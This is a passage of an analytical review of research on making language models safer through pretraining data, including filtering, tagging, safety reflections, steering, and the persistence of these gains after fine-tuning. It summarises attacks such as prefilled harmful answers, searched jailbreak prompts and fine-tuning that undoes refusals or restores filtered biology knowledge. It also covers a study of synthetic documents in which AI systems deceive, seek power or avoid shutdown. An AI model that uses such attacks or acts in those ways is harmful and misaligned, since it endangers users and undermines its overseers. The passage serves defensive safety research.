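Training a model to write safe text can leave it with few unsafe examples from which to learn recognition. As the rollouts become safer, more of the pairs contain two safe texts, and few critiques end in "Unsafe". If 95% of the target verdicts are "Safe", a model that always writes "Safe" gets 95% of them right without being able to recognise harm.

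Tan and colleagues ran into this failure when they trained on the critiques from every pair. They tested the model's verdicts on a validation set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, and it labelled fewer than 10% of the texts unsafe throughout training. Even if every "unsafe" label were correct, its accuracy could not exceed 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their solution is to use critiques only from pairs in which the judge labels one rollout safe and the other unsafe. Online DPO still uses all pairs. With this balanced training, the model's verdicts on the validation set stayed close to an even split between safe and unsafe, and their accuracy reached about 86%. However, this leaves fewer pairs for teaching recognition. Most rejected rollouts were already safe by step 100, so at most about 40% of the pairs were still usable.

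Choosing among four rollouts by the drifted verdicts still raised the safe rate on the unsafe XSTest questions from 56.8% to 68.5%. Each continuation gets eight verdicts, so a text with one "Unsafe" ranks below a text with none, even if the model almost always writes "Safe". Balanced training doubled this gain, from 11.7 to 23.5 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues also report that the model agreed with the judge on about 89% of the chosen rollouts after 100 steps. This is much weaker evidence than the 86% figure because the judge called more than 95% of the chosen rollouts safe by then, so a model that always wrote "Safe" would have agreed more often.

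An accuracy of 86% is good enough to rank eight continuations but may be too low for some other uses. Tan and colleagues suggest that a developer could block a continuation that the model itself calls unsafe. If 50 out of 1,000 continuations were unsafe and a single verdict were wrong 14% of the time for both safe and unsafe text, the model would catch 43 of the 50 unsafe continuations but also flag 133 of the 950 safe ones. About three quarters of the blocked text would then be harmless. These false alarms would matter less if the developer had the model write a new continuation instead of blocking the text.

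### Safety reflections in the corpus

A developer can also teach a model to recognise unsafe text by including safety judgements in the pretraining text. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), an early example, attached toxicity scores to training samples, either as numbers or as instructions in ordinary language. The aim was to steer the model towards writing non-toxic text, rather than to teach recognition.

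*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Reflection Pretraining, which places a safety label after the text it describes, so a model predicting the label has to recognise whether the text is safe. A program splits each document into segments of whole sentences, up to about 100 words each. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, labels each segment, and the program inserts the label after it. An "Unsafe" label also includes the type of harm and is followed by a marker that ends the text.

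The marker teaches the model to stop, whereas Tan and colleagues want a model to steer the forum post towards something better. A model trained on these reflections would add a few sentences, label them unsafe and end there. Because the label comes after the segment, some harmful text can appear first. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks how to break into a car, and the model writes a garbled first tip before it stops. To keep such text from users, a product would have to hold back each segment until the model had labelled it.

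The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They added reflections to both the pretraining and post-training data, and trained a comparison model with reflections only in post-training. They tested both on answers to harmful requests. Reflections in pretraining raised recall, the share of unsafe answers that the model flags, from 80.4% to 91.2%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. For every 100 unsafe answers, the model caught about 11 more and raised about three more false alarms.

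Qwen3Guard caught 91.3% of the unsafe answers on these benchmarks, so the model had become about as good as its teacher at detecting them. The difference between the two training schemes shrank as models got larger (up to 4 billion parameters, the largest size tested), because the version with reflections only in post-training improved quickly with size.

Li and colleagues then measured whether the models used this ability under attack. In one test, they prefilled the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, which is the closest of their tests to an unsafe prefix. In the others, they used an automated search to find tokens that would make the model comply when added to harmful requests from two benchmarks. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge found the model complied with.

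| Where the team put reflections | Prefilled answers | Searched prompts, DirectHarm4 | Searched prompts, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Reflections in pretraining gave no protection if the post-training data lacked them. They had lowered the base model's attack success rate when completing harmful openings from 9.9% to 2.9%, but ordinary post-training then taught the model to answer in a format without verdicts. The model may still have been able to recognise harm, but it no longer routinely checked for it.

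Most of the protection against prefilled answers came from post-training, which accounts for 46.6 points of the 56.8-point drop in attack success rate between the first and last rows. Adding reflections in pretraining cut the remaining attack success rate by more than half. The model with reflections was helpful on 96.0% of ordinary instructions, compared with 93.7% for the model without them, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more often in general.

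The frequency of the reflections seems to matter. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, prefilled answers succeeded 21.2% of the time with segments of up to 100 words and 33.0% with segments of up to 1,000. Li and colleagues also report that SafeLM, the model from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*, complied with 60.9% of the prefilled requests. SafeLM's pretraining text also contains safety tags, but at random positions, so a tag can come before the harm it refers to. The two models also differ in their data and post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags' position.

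### Unsafe answers from safe data in MedSafetyWorld

Li and colleagues also argue that a model would need to recognise unsafe text even if a developer could remove every unsafe document, because the model can combine safe facts into an unsafe answer. This is hard to test on web text, where nobody knows exactly what a model has learned. They therefore built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health outcomes, some of them labelled unsafe.

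Each fact in this world can be stated in two directions. The team counts the forward statement, "Drug B leads to heart failure", as safe because patients need to know about side effects. They count the reverse statement, "Heart failure can be caused by drug B", as harmful because someone who wants to cause heart failure could use it. Reverse statements about good outcomes, such as which drug lowers blood pressure, are safe.

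The team trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, then taught them to refuse harmful reverse questions. They attacked the models by prefilling the start of an answer and counted an attack as successful if the model named a correct drug.

Even with all harmful reverse statements removed from pretraining, the attack succeeded 30.6% of the time. The models had learned from forward statements that drug B causes heart failure, and from safe reverse statements how to go from an outcome back to a drug. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings was less effective than removing them, and the attack succeeded 43.0% of the time, because a warning that drug B can be used to cause heart failure still identifies the drug.

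Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought the attack success rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9% because the models no longer knew about side effects. With safety reflections in both pretraining and post-training, the attack succeeded 7.6% of the time and accuracy was 75.0%. With reflections only in post-training, it succeeded 44.2% of the time, so including them in pretraining made a much larger difference than in the experiments on real text.

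The result depends on what counts as safe data. The forward statements already contain the dangerous fact, and the label "safe" describes only how they present it. A judge that calls the back-gate sentence safe makes a similar mistake. But MedSafetyWorld uses invented names in fixed templates and tiny models, so its percentages don't indicate how often a model trained on filtered web text would do the same.

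The experiment doesn't test Tan and colleagues' method either, because it rewrote whole statements and used next-token training. Li and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary and suggest combining them, but don't train such a model.

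## Removing unsafe text or training on it

A developer can delete unsafe text before training starts instead of teaching a model to continue it safely. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, most developers already use simple filters that remove a little harmful content, such as pages with explicit profanity. Some leading developers have said publicly that they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data, but according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

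Tan and colleagues and Maini and colleagues think that deletion alone is a mistake. Put together, their reasoning amounts to an argument from exposure:

1. Deployed models will meet unsafe text.
2. A model that never saw such text in training has not learned to respond to it well.
3. Training can give a model practice on unsafe text without teaching it the harm.
4. Therefore developers should keep unsafe prefixes in the training data.

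Deployed models receive unsafe text as input. A user can paste in the forum post that calls a family vermin and ask for a summary, and an assistant that searches the web will retrieve text more harmful than that post.

It is less clear that this practice has to happen in pretraining. Developers also train models on harmful requests afterwards, so a model that trained on no abusive text in pretraining can still practise before release. The argument supports keeping unsafe prefixes in pretraining only if practising then has some benefit that later training can't provide.

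The standard for a good response also depends on the harm. To summarise the forum post well, the assistant must recognise the insult and not join in, which probably takes some familiarity with insults. But if a user asks how to make a virus spread more easily, an assistant that doesn't know the answer gives no dangerous help.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues make the strongest case for removal. They wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo a model's trained refusals, but an attacker has to supply any dangerous knowledge the model never learned.

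The team pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tried to keep some of them ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms that a language model extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

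The word search flags nothing in about 92% of pretraining documents, so the classifier only has to check the rest, and the whole pipeline uses less than 1% as much computing as training. In the main stage of pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only for one model's final 50 billion tokens, where it kept harmless biology text that the word search alone would have removed.

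To measure dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this version. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

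O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. The researchers don't consider that many steps, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, and mention that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

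These results count against the claim that a model has to see harmful text to respond well to it. When a question calls for a rare fact, not knowing that fact keeps a model from giving a harmful answer, even if it has never trained on harmful text.

Filtering stops working when the prompt contains the information that was filtered out. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the models trained on filtered data answered well. Filtering lowers the probability p(y | x) of a dangerous answer y when the prompt x only asks for it, but not when x already contains the information. An unsafe prefix can be of either kind, and a half-finished laboratory protocol probably contains much of the information.

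O'Brien and colleagues could block these answers by adding circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking needs examples of harmful text, so the most effective combination removed the text from pretraining and trained the model on it afterwards with a different objective. Even this combination failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

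The weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the right abstract could read it without a model's help. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even use the weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

### Deleting what the model learned

A filter can remove only the text it detects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier has a precision of only 44% when it catches 98% of the target documents, so more than half of what it flags at that setting would be harmless.

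Shilov and colleagues instead propose localising knowledge of the dangerous subject in a few reserved parameters. Documents that a classifier flags update only those parameters. The program switches the reserved parameters off for a sample of documents that the classifier confidently labels harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

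This method tolerates labelling errors because, once the reserved parameters have specialised, dangerous text that the classifier missed changes mainly those parameters. In one test, the team tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

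Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 350 fine-tuning steps to restore it, the same as for a model trained with a strict filter, compared with 50 steps after a post-training unlearning method. Their method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability. However, the largest model had only 254 million parameters, and they expect their method, like filtering, to be weak when dangerous information is in the prompt.

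Localisation trains a model on unsafe text but stores what it learns from that text in reserved parameters, which can then be deleted. This suits text such as virus protocols but perhaps not abuse, because deleting those parameters could also remove the model's ability to recognise an insult.

### Good and bad tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early attempt to let a model learn from unsafe text without imitating it. Their most successful method, conditional training, works like this:

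1. A program splits each document into sentences, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, estimates the probability that each sentence is toxic.
2. The program puts a "good" tag before every sentence that scores below a threshold and a "bad" tag before every other sentence.
3. The model learns to predict the tagged text, including the tags, with the usual next-token loss.
4. To generate text, the program supplies the "good" tag and lets the model continue.

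For one sentence y after a prefix x, the model's prediction is a mixture of two modes:

p(y | x) = p(good | x) · p(y | x, good) + p(bad | x) · p(y | x, bad).

Supplying the "good" tag removes the second term. If a forum page contains an insult followed by a polite objection, the insult gets a "bad" tag and the objection a "good" one, so the model trains on a real example of text that turns from abusive to acceptable. This may be why tagging individual sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents. However, Detoxify could mislabel an objection that quotes the insult.

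Conditional training leaves the model able to write abuse. The model learns the "bad" sentences as thoroughly as the "good" ones, and anyone who controls the tag can ask for them. The claim that training can give practice without teaching the harm is therefore true only in the sense that the model doesn't produce the harm by default. That may be enough for abuse, but it clearly isn't for a weapons protocol, because the model has still memorised the details.

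Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. To measure toxicity, they generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaged their Detoxify scores. The ordinary model scored 0.0141 and the model with tags scored 0.0011, a drop of 92%. Some of this drop could reflect quirks of Detoxify, which also labelled the training data. The model with tags did slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting a passage's last word, so it didn't become less toxic by writing nonsense.

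They also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, improving its prompts over ten rounds. The model with tags stayed less toxic than the ordinary model throughout, but its replies became more toxic each round, with no sign of levelling off.

A simple filter was almost as good. The team trained another model without the most toxic documents, and it was among the most robust in the provocation test, even though it had seen much less abuse. This is evidence against the claim that a model needs exposure to abuse to respond to it safely, but it isn't decisive, because the filter used each document's average toxicity score and would have left some toxic sentences in.

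### Why early tags beat late ones

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could wait and fix the model later. They took one ordinary model halfway through pretraining and another 90% of the way through, and trained them on tagged text for the remaining tokens. Both ended up more toxic than the model trained with tags from the start, and the model switched at 90% was more toxic than the one switched halfway.

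They argue that a model that has learned to imitate abuse has to unlearn it, and that large language models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data. But the model with early tags was also trained on more tagged text, 3.3 billion tokens compared with about 1.7 billion and 0.3 billion for the other two. Separating the benefit of starting early from the benefit of training on more tagged text would require giving each model the same amount.

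The cause may not matter much to a developer choosing between the two. Post-training usually takes up far less than 10% of training, so even the shorter correction was longer than usual. The comparison is less informative about current post-training methods. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning as a late correction but left it out because their version did worse than supervised training.

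Google later used similar tags to pretrain PaLM 2, a much larger model. Korbak and colleagues note that this reduced toxicity even though only a fraction of the text had tags.

### From 38.8% to 8.4%

Maini and colleagues combined filtering, rewriting and tags. They report that safety pretraining cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. The models they compared differ in several ways.

All the models had 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, each was trained to follow instructions on a mixture of data that included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this training, they all complied with almost no harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which weakened the refusals. The 38.8% figure is for the model pretrained on raw web text, after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

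Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining data step by step, using the safety scores from 0 (safest) to 5 that they had given to web pages:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal dialogues based on pages with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
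| Adding articles of moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding harm tags | about 8% |

Changing the data therefore accounts for 18.8 of the 30.4 points. The other 11.6 come from the harm tags and probably also from a different way of generating text.

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly worse, which Maini and colleagues attribute to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. This is their main evidence for the claim that a model can't learn to respond well to text it never saw. But the difference is only five points and could have other causes. Pages with a score of 0 may cover fewer subjects, and the team warns that training on them alone risks losing factual knowledge. The model also saw harmful requests in post-training, so the result applies only to exposure in pretraining.

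The next three steps, which mostly used rewritten text, lowered the rate to 20.0%. The refusal dialogues contain harmful requests, but a page that insulted immigrants would appear only as a lesson about the insult or a conversation in which someone declines to write one. These gains support teaching a model about harmful subjects but don't show that it needs the original unsafe prefixes.

Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten pages, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. It produced the lowest rate of the four data changes only because it was added last.

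### Harm tags and SafeBeam

Harm tagging puts real unsafe text back into pretraining. A program inserts a special marker at random positions in each unsafe passage until the markers make up about 5% of its length. Safe passages are left unmarked. The team also added tagged examples to post-training so the model would keep using the marker.

Because the positions are random, the model can't predict exactly where a marker will come. The best it can do is estimate how likely the passage is to be one of the unsafe ones:

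p(marker next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | text so far).

If the model gives the marker a probability of 0.04, for example, it estimates an 80% chance that the passage is unsafe. A search method called SafeBeam uses this estimate during generation. Like ordinary beam search, it keeps several partial texts at once and extends each by one token at a time:

1. The program extends each partial text with several likely next tokens.
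2. For each extended text, it looks up the probability that a harm marker would come next.
3. It discards the half of the texts with the highest marker probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the most likely texts and repeats the process.

Because the estimate covers the whole passage, SafeBeam could in principle steer away from the sentence about the unlocked back gate, which a judge that reads only the continuation would rate as safe. But the markers apply to whole passages, so if a page contains an insult and a reply that condemns it, the reply gets markers too. SafeBeam might then favour a harmless change of subject over criticism of the insult.

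SafeBeam also only compares candidates with each other, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless, and keeps the less harmful half when all are harmful.

A model could also learn to rely too heavily on the random markers and treat users' prompts as safe because they never contain any. In training, a 60-token stretch of an unsafe passage has only about a 5% chance of containing no marker (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05).

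The 8.4% figure probably requires SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues evaluate the safety-pretrained model with and without SafeBeam in their main comparison. They report 8.4% in their abstract and about 8% for harm tags in a later experiment, but don't name the search method in either place. Since the data changes alone reach 20.0% and SafeBeam makes use of the tags, it probably accounts for the remaining drop. A developer who copied the data but generated text normally might not reach 8.4%.

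The timing of the tags also mattered. When Maini and colleagues added them only in post-training, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30%. As in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, the model given tags during pretraining was also trained on far more tagged text.

### The completion test

Most of these results concern requests to an assistant. Maini and colleagues also tested their models right after pretraining, by rewriting harmful requests as openings for the models to continue. For instance, a request for a threatening letter could become the letter's first line.

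The ordinary base model completed 44% of these openings harmfully, and the safety-pretrained model 11%. This is the closest their paper comes to a test on unsafe prefixes, and it shows that a model can continue them more safely without training on rewritten suffixes. The drop of three quarters is similar to the four fifths that Tan and colleagues report for unsafe web text. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the openings started as requests for specific harmful behaviour, while Tan and colleagues' prefixes came from web pages.

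A useful experiment would train one model on full rewrites of a set of unsafe pages and another on the same pages with their original prefixes and rewritten suffixes. If both models did equally well on held-out unsafe prefixes, a developer could leave the original prefixes out of training.

### Adding abuse on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* goes further than keeping some unsafe text in the pretraining data. The researchers added 4chan posts and trained on them with ordinary next-token prediction, which teaches a model the harm in the posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models with about a billion parameters on each mixture.

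They then applied several corrections and scored the models' continuations with Perspective. The table compares training on no 4chan text with training on 10% 4chan text, the share that gave the best results for steering. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
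| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model after any of the five corrections, though it was clearly more toxic without one.

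Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction that represents toxicity. The researchers suspect that exposure makes this direction easier to isolate. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so features share directions. If v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, its entanglement is

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|.

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is independent of all the others and 1 if another feature lies along the same line. When toxicity is highly entangled, steering away from it also disturbs unrelated features. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the internal activity more accurately after the models were trained on 4chan text, as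 expected if the added text makes toxicity less entangled.

Strong steering also worsens ordinary text prediction, and it did so more for the 4chan model. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which gave about the same prediction loss (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3).

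The DPO result is more convincing because the prediction losses were almost equal (2.73 and 2.71) and the 4chan model scored much better on both sets of prompts. DPO is also closer to how developers normally correct their models.

The benefit against deliberate attacks is less certain. With strong steering, attack prompts found by search succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With only 200 prompts, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

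These experiments support training on abusive text even though it made the base model more abusive, because later training corrected the model more effectively. The benefit depends on that correction happening and lasting. A developer who publishes the base model would be releasing the more toxic version. The best amount of abusive text is also unclear, since the models with 4chan text trained on more text overall, and the researchers expect the best share to differ for other models and datasets.

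### Knowledge and abuse

Filtering worked well for O'Brien and colleagues but slightly raised the attack success rate for Maini and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because dangerous knowledge and harmful tendencies arise differently. A virus protocol depends on precise details from a few documents, and a model that never read those documents can't easily guess the details. An insult takes no special knowledge, so a model that has learned ordinary words for families and animals can call a family vermin even if it has never read a hateful post.

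They call this a hypothesis, but other evidence fits it. When they tested Maini and colleagues' models, a version pretrained on filtered data wasn't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered model, and a few examples in the prompt could make it give harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems better at limiting broad areas of knowledge than narrower behaviours. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that some still produced unsafe pictures after training on data from which a filter had removed every image it flagged as unsafe.

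Filtering can still help against abuse. Korbak and colleagues' filtered models were less toxic, and so were those of Longpre and colleagues, though the latter were somewhat worse at recognising toxic text. But filtering didn't eliminate the tendency to produce toxic text. The case for keeping unsafe prefixes is therefore fairly good for abusive language, provided that the training steers the model away from imitating them.

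The case for training on unsafe text is much weaker when the text contains dangerous technical knowledge, because removing it gives protection that is hard to undo and ordinary users lose little. Some material should be removed regardless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols, since no developer benefits from having either in its corpus.

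Tan and colleagues' results mostly concern abuse and sexual content, so they are little evidence of how a model would continue a half-finished weapons protocol. Training on such protocols as prefixes would also be risky. The loss wouldn't reward the model for reproducing the prefix, but a safe suffix could repeat some of the protocol's details, much as the warnings in MedSafetyWorld still included the dangerous drug's name.

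A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from the training data still has to prepare the model for users who paste it in. The developer could train the model on protocols with the critical steps missing, so that it learns to recognise dangerous protocols without learning the method. Many pages would need to be partly removed and partly used for training. If a hateful forum post includes working instructions for a bomb, a developer could cut the instructions and keep the rest as an unsafe prefix.

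## Whether the gain survives later training

A developer who has taught a base model to continue unsafe prefixes safely will still post-train it before release, and customers may then fine-tune it. This later training changes the parameters that produce the safe continuations, and most of it rewards other behavior.

Advocates of early intervention reply that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour added later. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a paper about when to introduce specialised training data, cites this as a finding of two studies, Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* and the timing study described below. Tan and colleagues use a similar idea to argue for addressing safety during pretraining.

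The claim is that some benefit of safety pretraining remains after post-training, and that the same safety training would have lasted less well if the developer had done it later. Evidence for the first part doesn't necessarily support the second.

### How to test for persistence

Start with two base models that differ only in their safety pretraining, a treated model T and a control C. Let S be a model's score on a safety test, and let P(T) and P(C) be the two models after identical post-training. The gain before and after post-training is

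G_before = S(T) − S(C)

G_after = S(P(T)) − S(P(C)).

If G_after is above zero, some of the gain survived. The developer can then fine-tune both models on harmless data and test them again. Testing the second part of the claim requires a third model, which starts as C and receives the same safety data, in the same amount, during post-training.

Final scores alone can be misleading. Post-training may teach both models to refuse nearly every request in the test, which hides any difference between them. Maini and colleagues' models, for example, showed clear differences only after fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A model can also end with a higher score because it started with one, even if its score fell more during later training, so a study of whether the gain lasts should report the drop as well as the final score.

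In their safety chapter, Tan and colleagues report no test of whether the gain survives later training. They measure safe rates as soon as their own training ends, with no instruction tuning, benign fine-tuning or attack in between.

The researchers did run this kind of test for reasoning. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to further train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had already trained to think before predicting text. Its average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks reached 0.38, compared with 0.12 for a base model that received the same reinforcement learning without the earlier training. So an advantage gained before post-training can outlast it. But here post-training rewarded the same skill, whereas training a chat assistant doesn't normally reward a model for continuing a half-finished forum post well.

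### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

One reason to want safety in pretraining is that safety added afterwards can be shallow, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) argues. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the finding, safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

Suppose that a is a harmful answer to a request q, and that its first k tokens are an agreement to help. The probability of the answer is

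p(a | q) = p(a₁, …, a_k | q) · p(a_k₊₁, …, a_T | q, a₁, …, a_k).

Training on refusals can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, the chance of an agreeable opening. Suppose safety training cuts that chance from 90% to 1%, but the model still completes 90% of such openings harmfully. It then answers harmfully less than 1% of the time. If someone supplies the opening, the rate rises to 90%. If harmless fine-tuning raises the chance of an agreeable opening to 20%, the rate becomes 18%, although the new data contained nothing harmful. Something like this may explain the effect of GSM8K, where every answer starts by working on the problem.

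Qi and colleagues proposed to train models on recoveries. Each example contains a harmful request q, the opening h of a harmful answer, and a refusal r that breaks off from it. The model learns to produce r, so the loss is

−log π_θ(r | q, h).

This loss has the same form as the one for a rewritten suffix, −log π_θ(ŷ | x). In both cases the harmful text is context, and the model trains only on what comes next. But a recovery follows a request and is written in the assistant's voice, so an abrupt refusal fits there, though it wouldn't in a forum post.

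Safe suffixes likely have an advantage because they cover a much wider range of text and can begin deep inside a document. The likely advantage of recoveries is that they match the format of a prefilled answer in a deployed assistant. The format may matter a lot, since Tan and colleagues' training helped much less on direct requests than on web text. Their safety chapter has no test on prefilled answers, so it's unclear how well safe suffixes would protect against them.

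Li and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Ji and colleagues that models given further training tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. If this is right, it is a clear reason to pretrain for safety, because the model would revert towards safer behaviour.

Li and colleagues found that ordinary post-training erased the safety gain when reflections appeared only in pretraining, so the gain can't be relied on to survive later training. It lasted when reflections appeared in both pretraining and post-training, and they report that it also protected against attacks that fine-tune the model.

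### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* is the main study of timing. Its five authors, Sam, Goyal, Maini, Robey and Kolter, had all worked on *Safety Pretraining*, and they reused its data and harm tags. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model received no safety interventions and trained only on text that the team considered safe. For the others, the team introduced the interventions at the start or after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and used only safe text until then.

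Sam and colleagues tested the models at three points:

1. They had each base model complete the openings of harmful requests.
2. They gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and tested them on four benchmarks of harmful requests.
3. They fine-tuned the models on GSM8K for one pass through the data and tested them again.

They also attacked the models with prompts found by automated search. At every stage, they generated answers both with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, which uses the harm tags to steer generation. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models.

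| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| Searched attack prompts | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The differences between starting points were clearest after training on GSM8K, which would make sense if instruction tuning had hidden them.

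Earlier starts didn't make the models refuse more harmless requests under ordinary sampling, and may have made them refuse slightly fewer. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of these requests, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to distinguish safe from unsafe web text using the models' internal activity. The classifiers did best when the interventions had started at 0% and included harm tags. That starting point did not produce the safest text under ordinary sampling, so again, better recognition of unsafe text did not mean safer output. SafeBeam directly uses what the model has learned about the tags, which may explain why an early start helps there.

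In their abstract, Sam and colleagues recommend intervening early. That is fair when the alternative is never intervening. But if the effects of earlier intervention always lasted longer, starting at 0% of pretraining should also have given the best results under ordinary sampling, and it did not. They suggest that a model may form more durable safety behaviour if it first learns from ordinary safe text.

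The paper acknowledges that models that started the interventions earlier also saw more safety data. The interventions were present for 600 billion tokens of training when they started at 0%, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. More safety data can't by itself explain why starting at 20% beat starting at 0%, but it could explain why 20% did better than 60% after training on GSM8K. The poor results of the model that never received the interventions show that they helped, but not that they had to start early, because that model's training differed in content as well as timing.

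The error bands cover variation from repeated sampling of each model, but not from pretraining the models again. The differences between 0% and 20% are small, so repeating the pretraining could change the order.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to the test set out above. They asked whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to misbehave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. In one version the AI chooses well, and in another it deceives people, seeks power or avoids being shut down.

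The team then post-trained all the models in the same way, with two passes over 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. They tested the models on 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on questions whose scenarios had matching documents. The post-trained models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

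| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added only at the end | 74% | 43% |

The gap produced by the documents about well-behaved AI shrank from 36 percentage points to 25 after identical post-training. The gap was about as large on questions without matching documents (31% versus 7%). This is good evidence for the first part of the persistence claim, although the team trained only one model of each kind.

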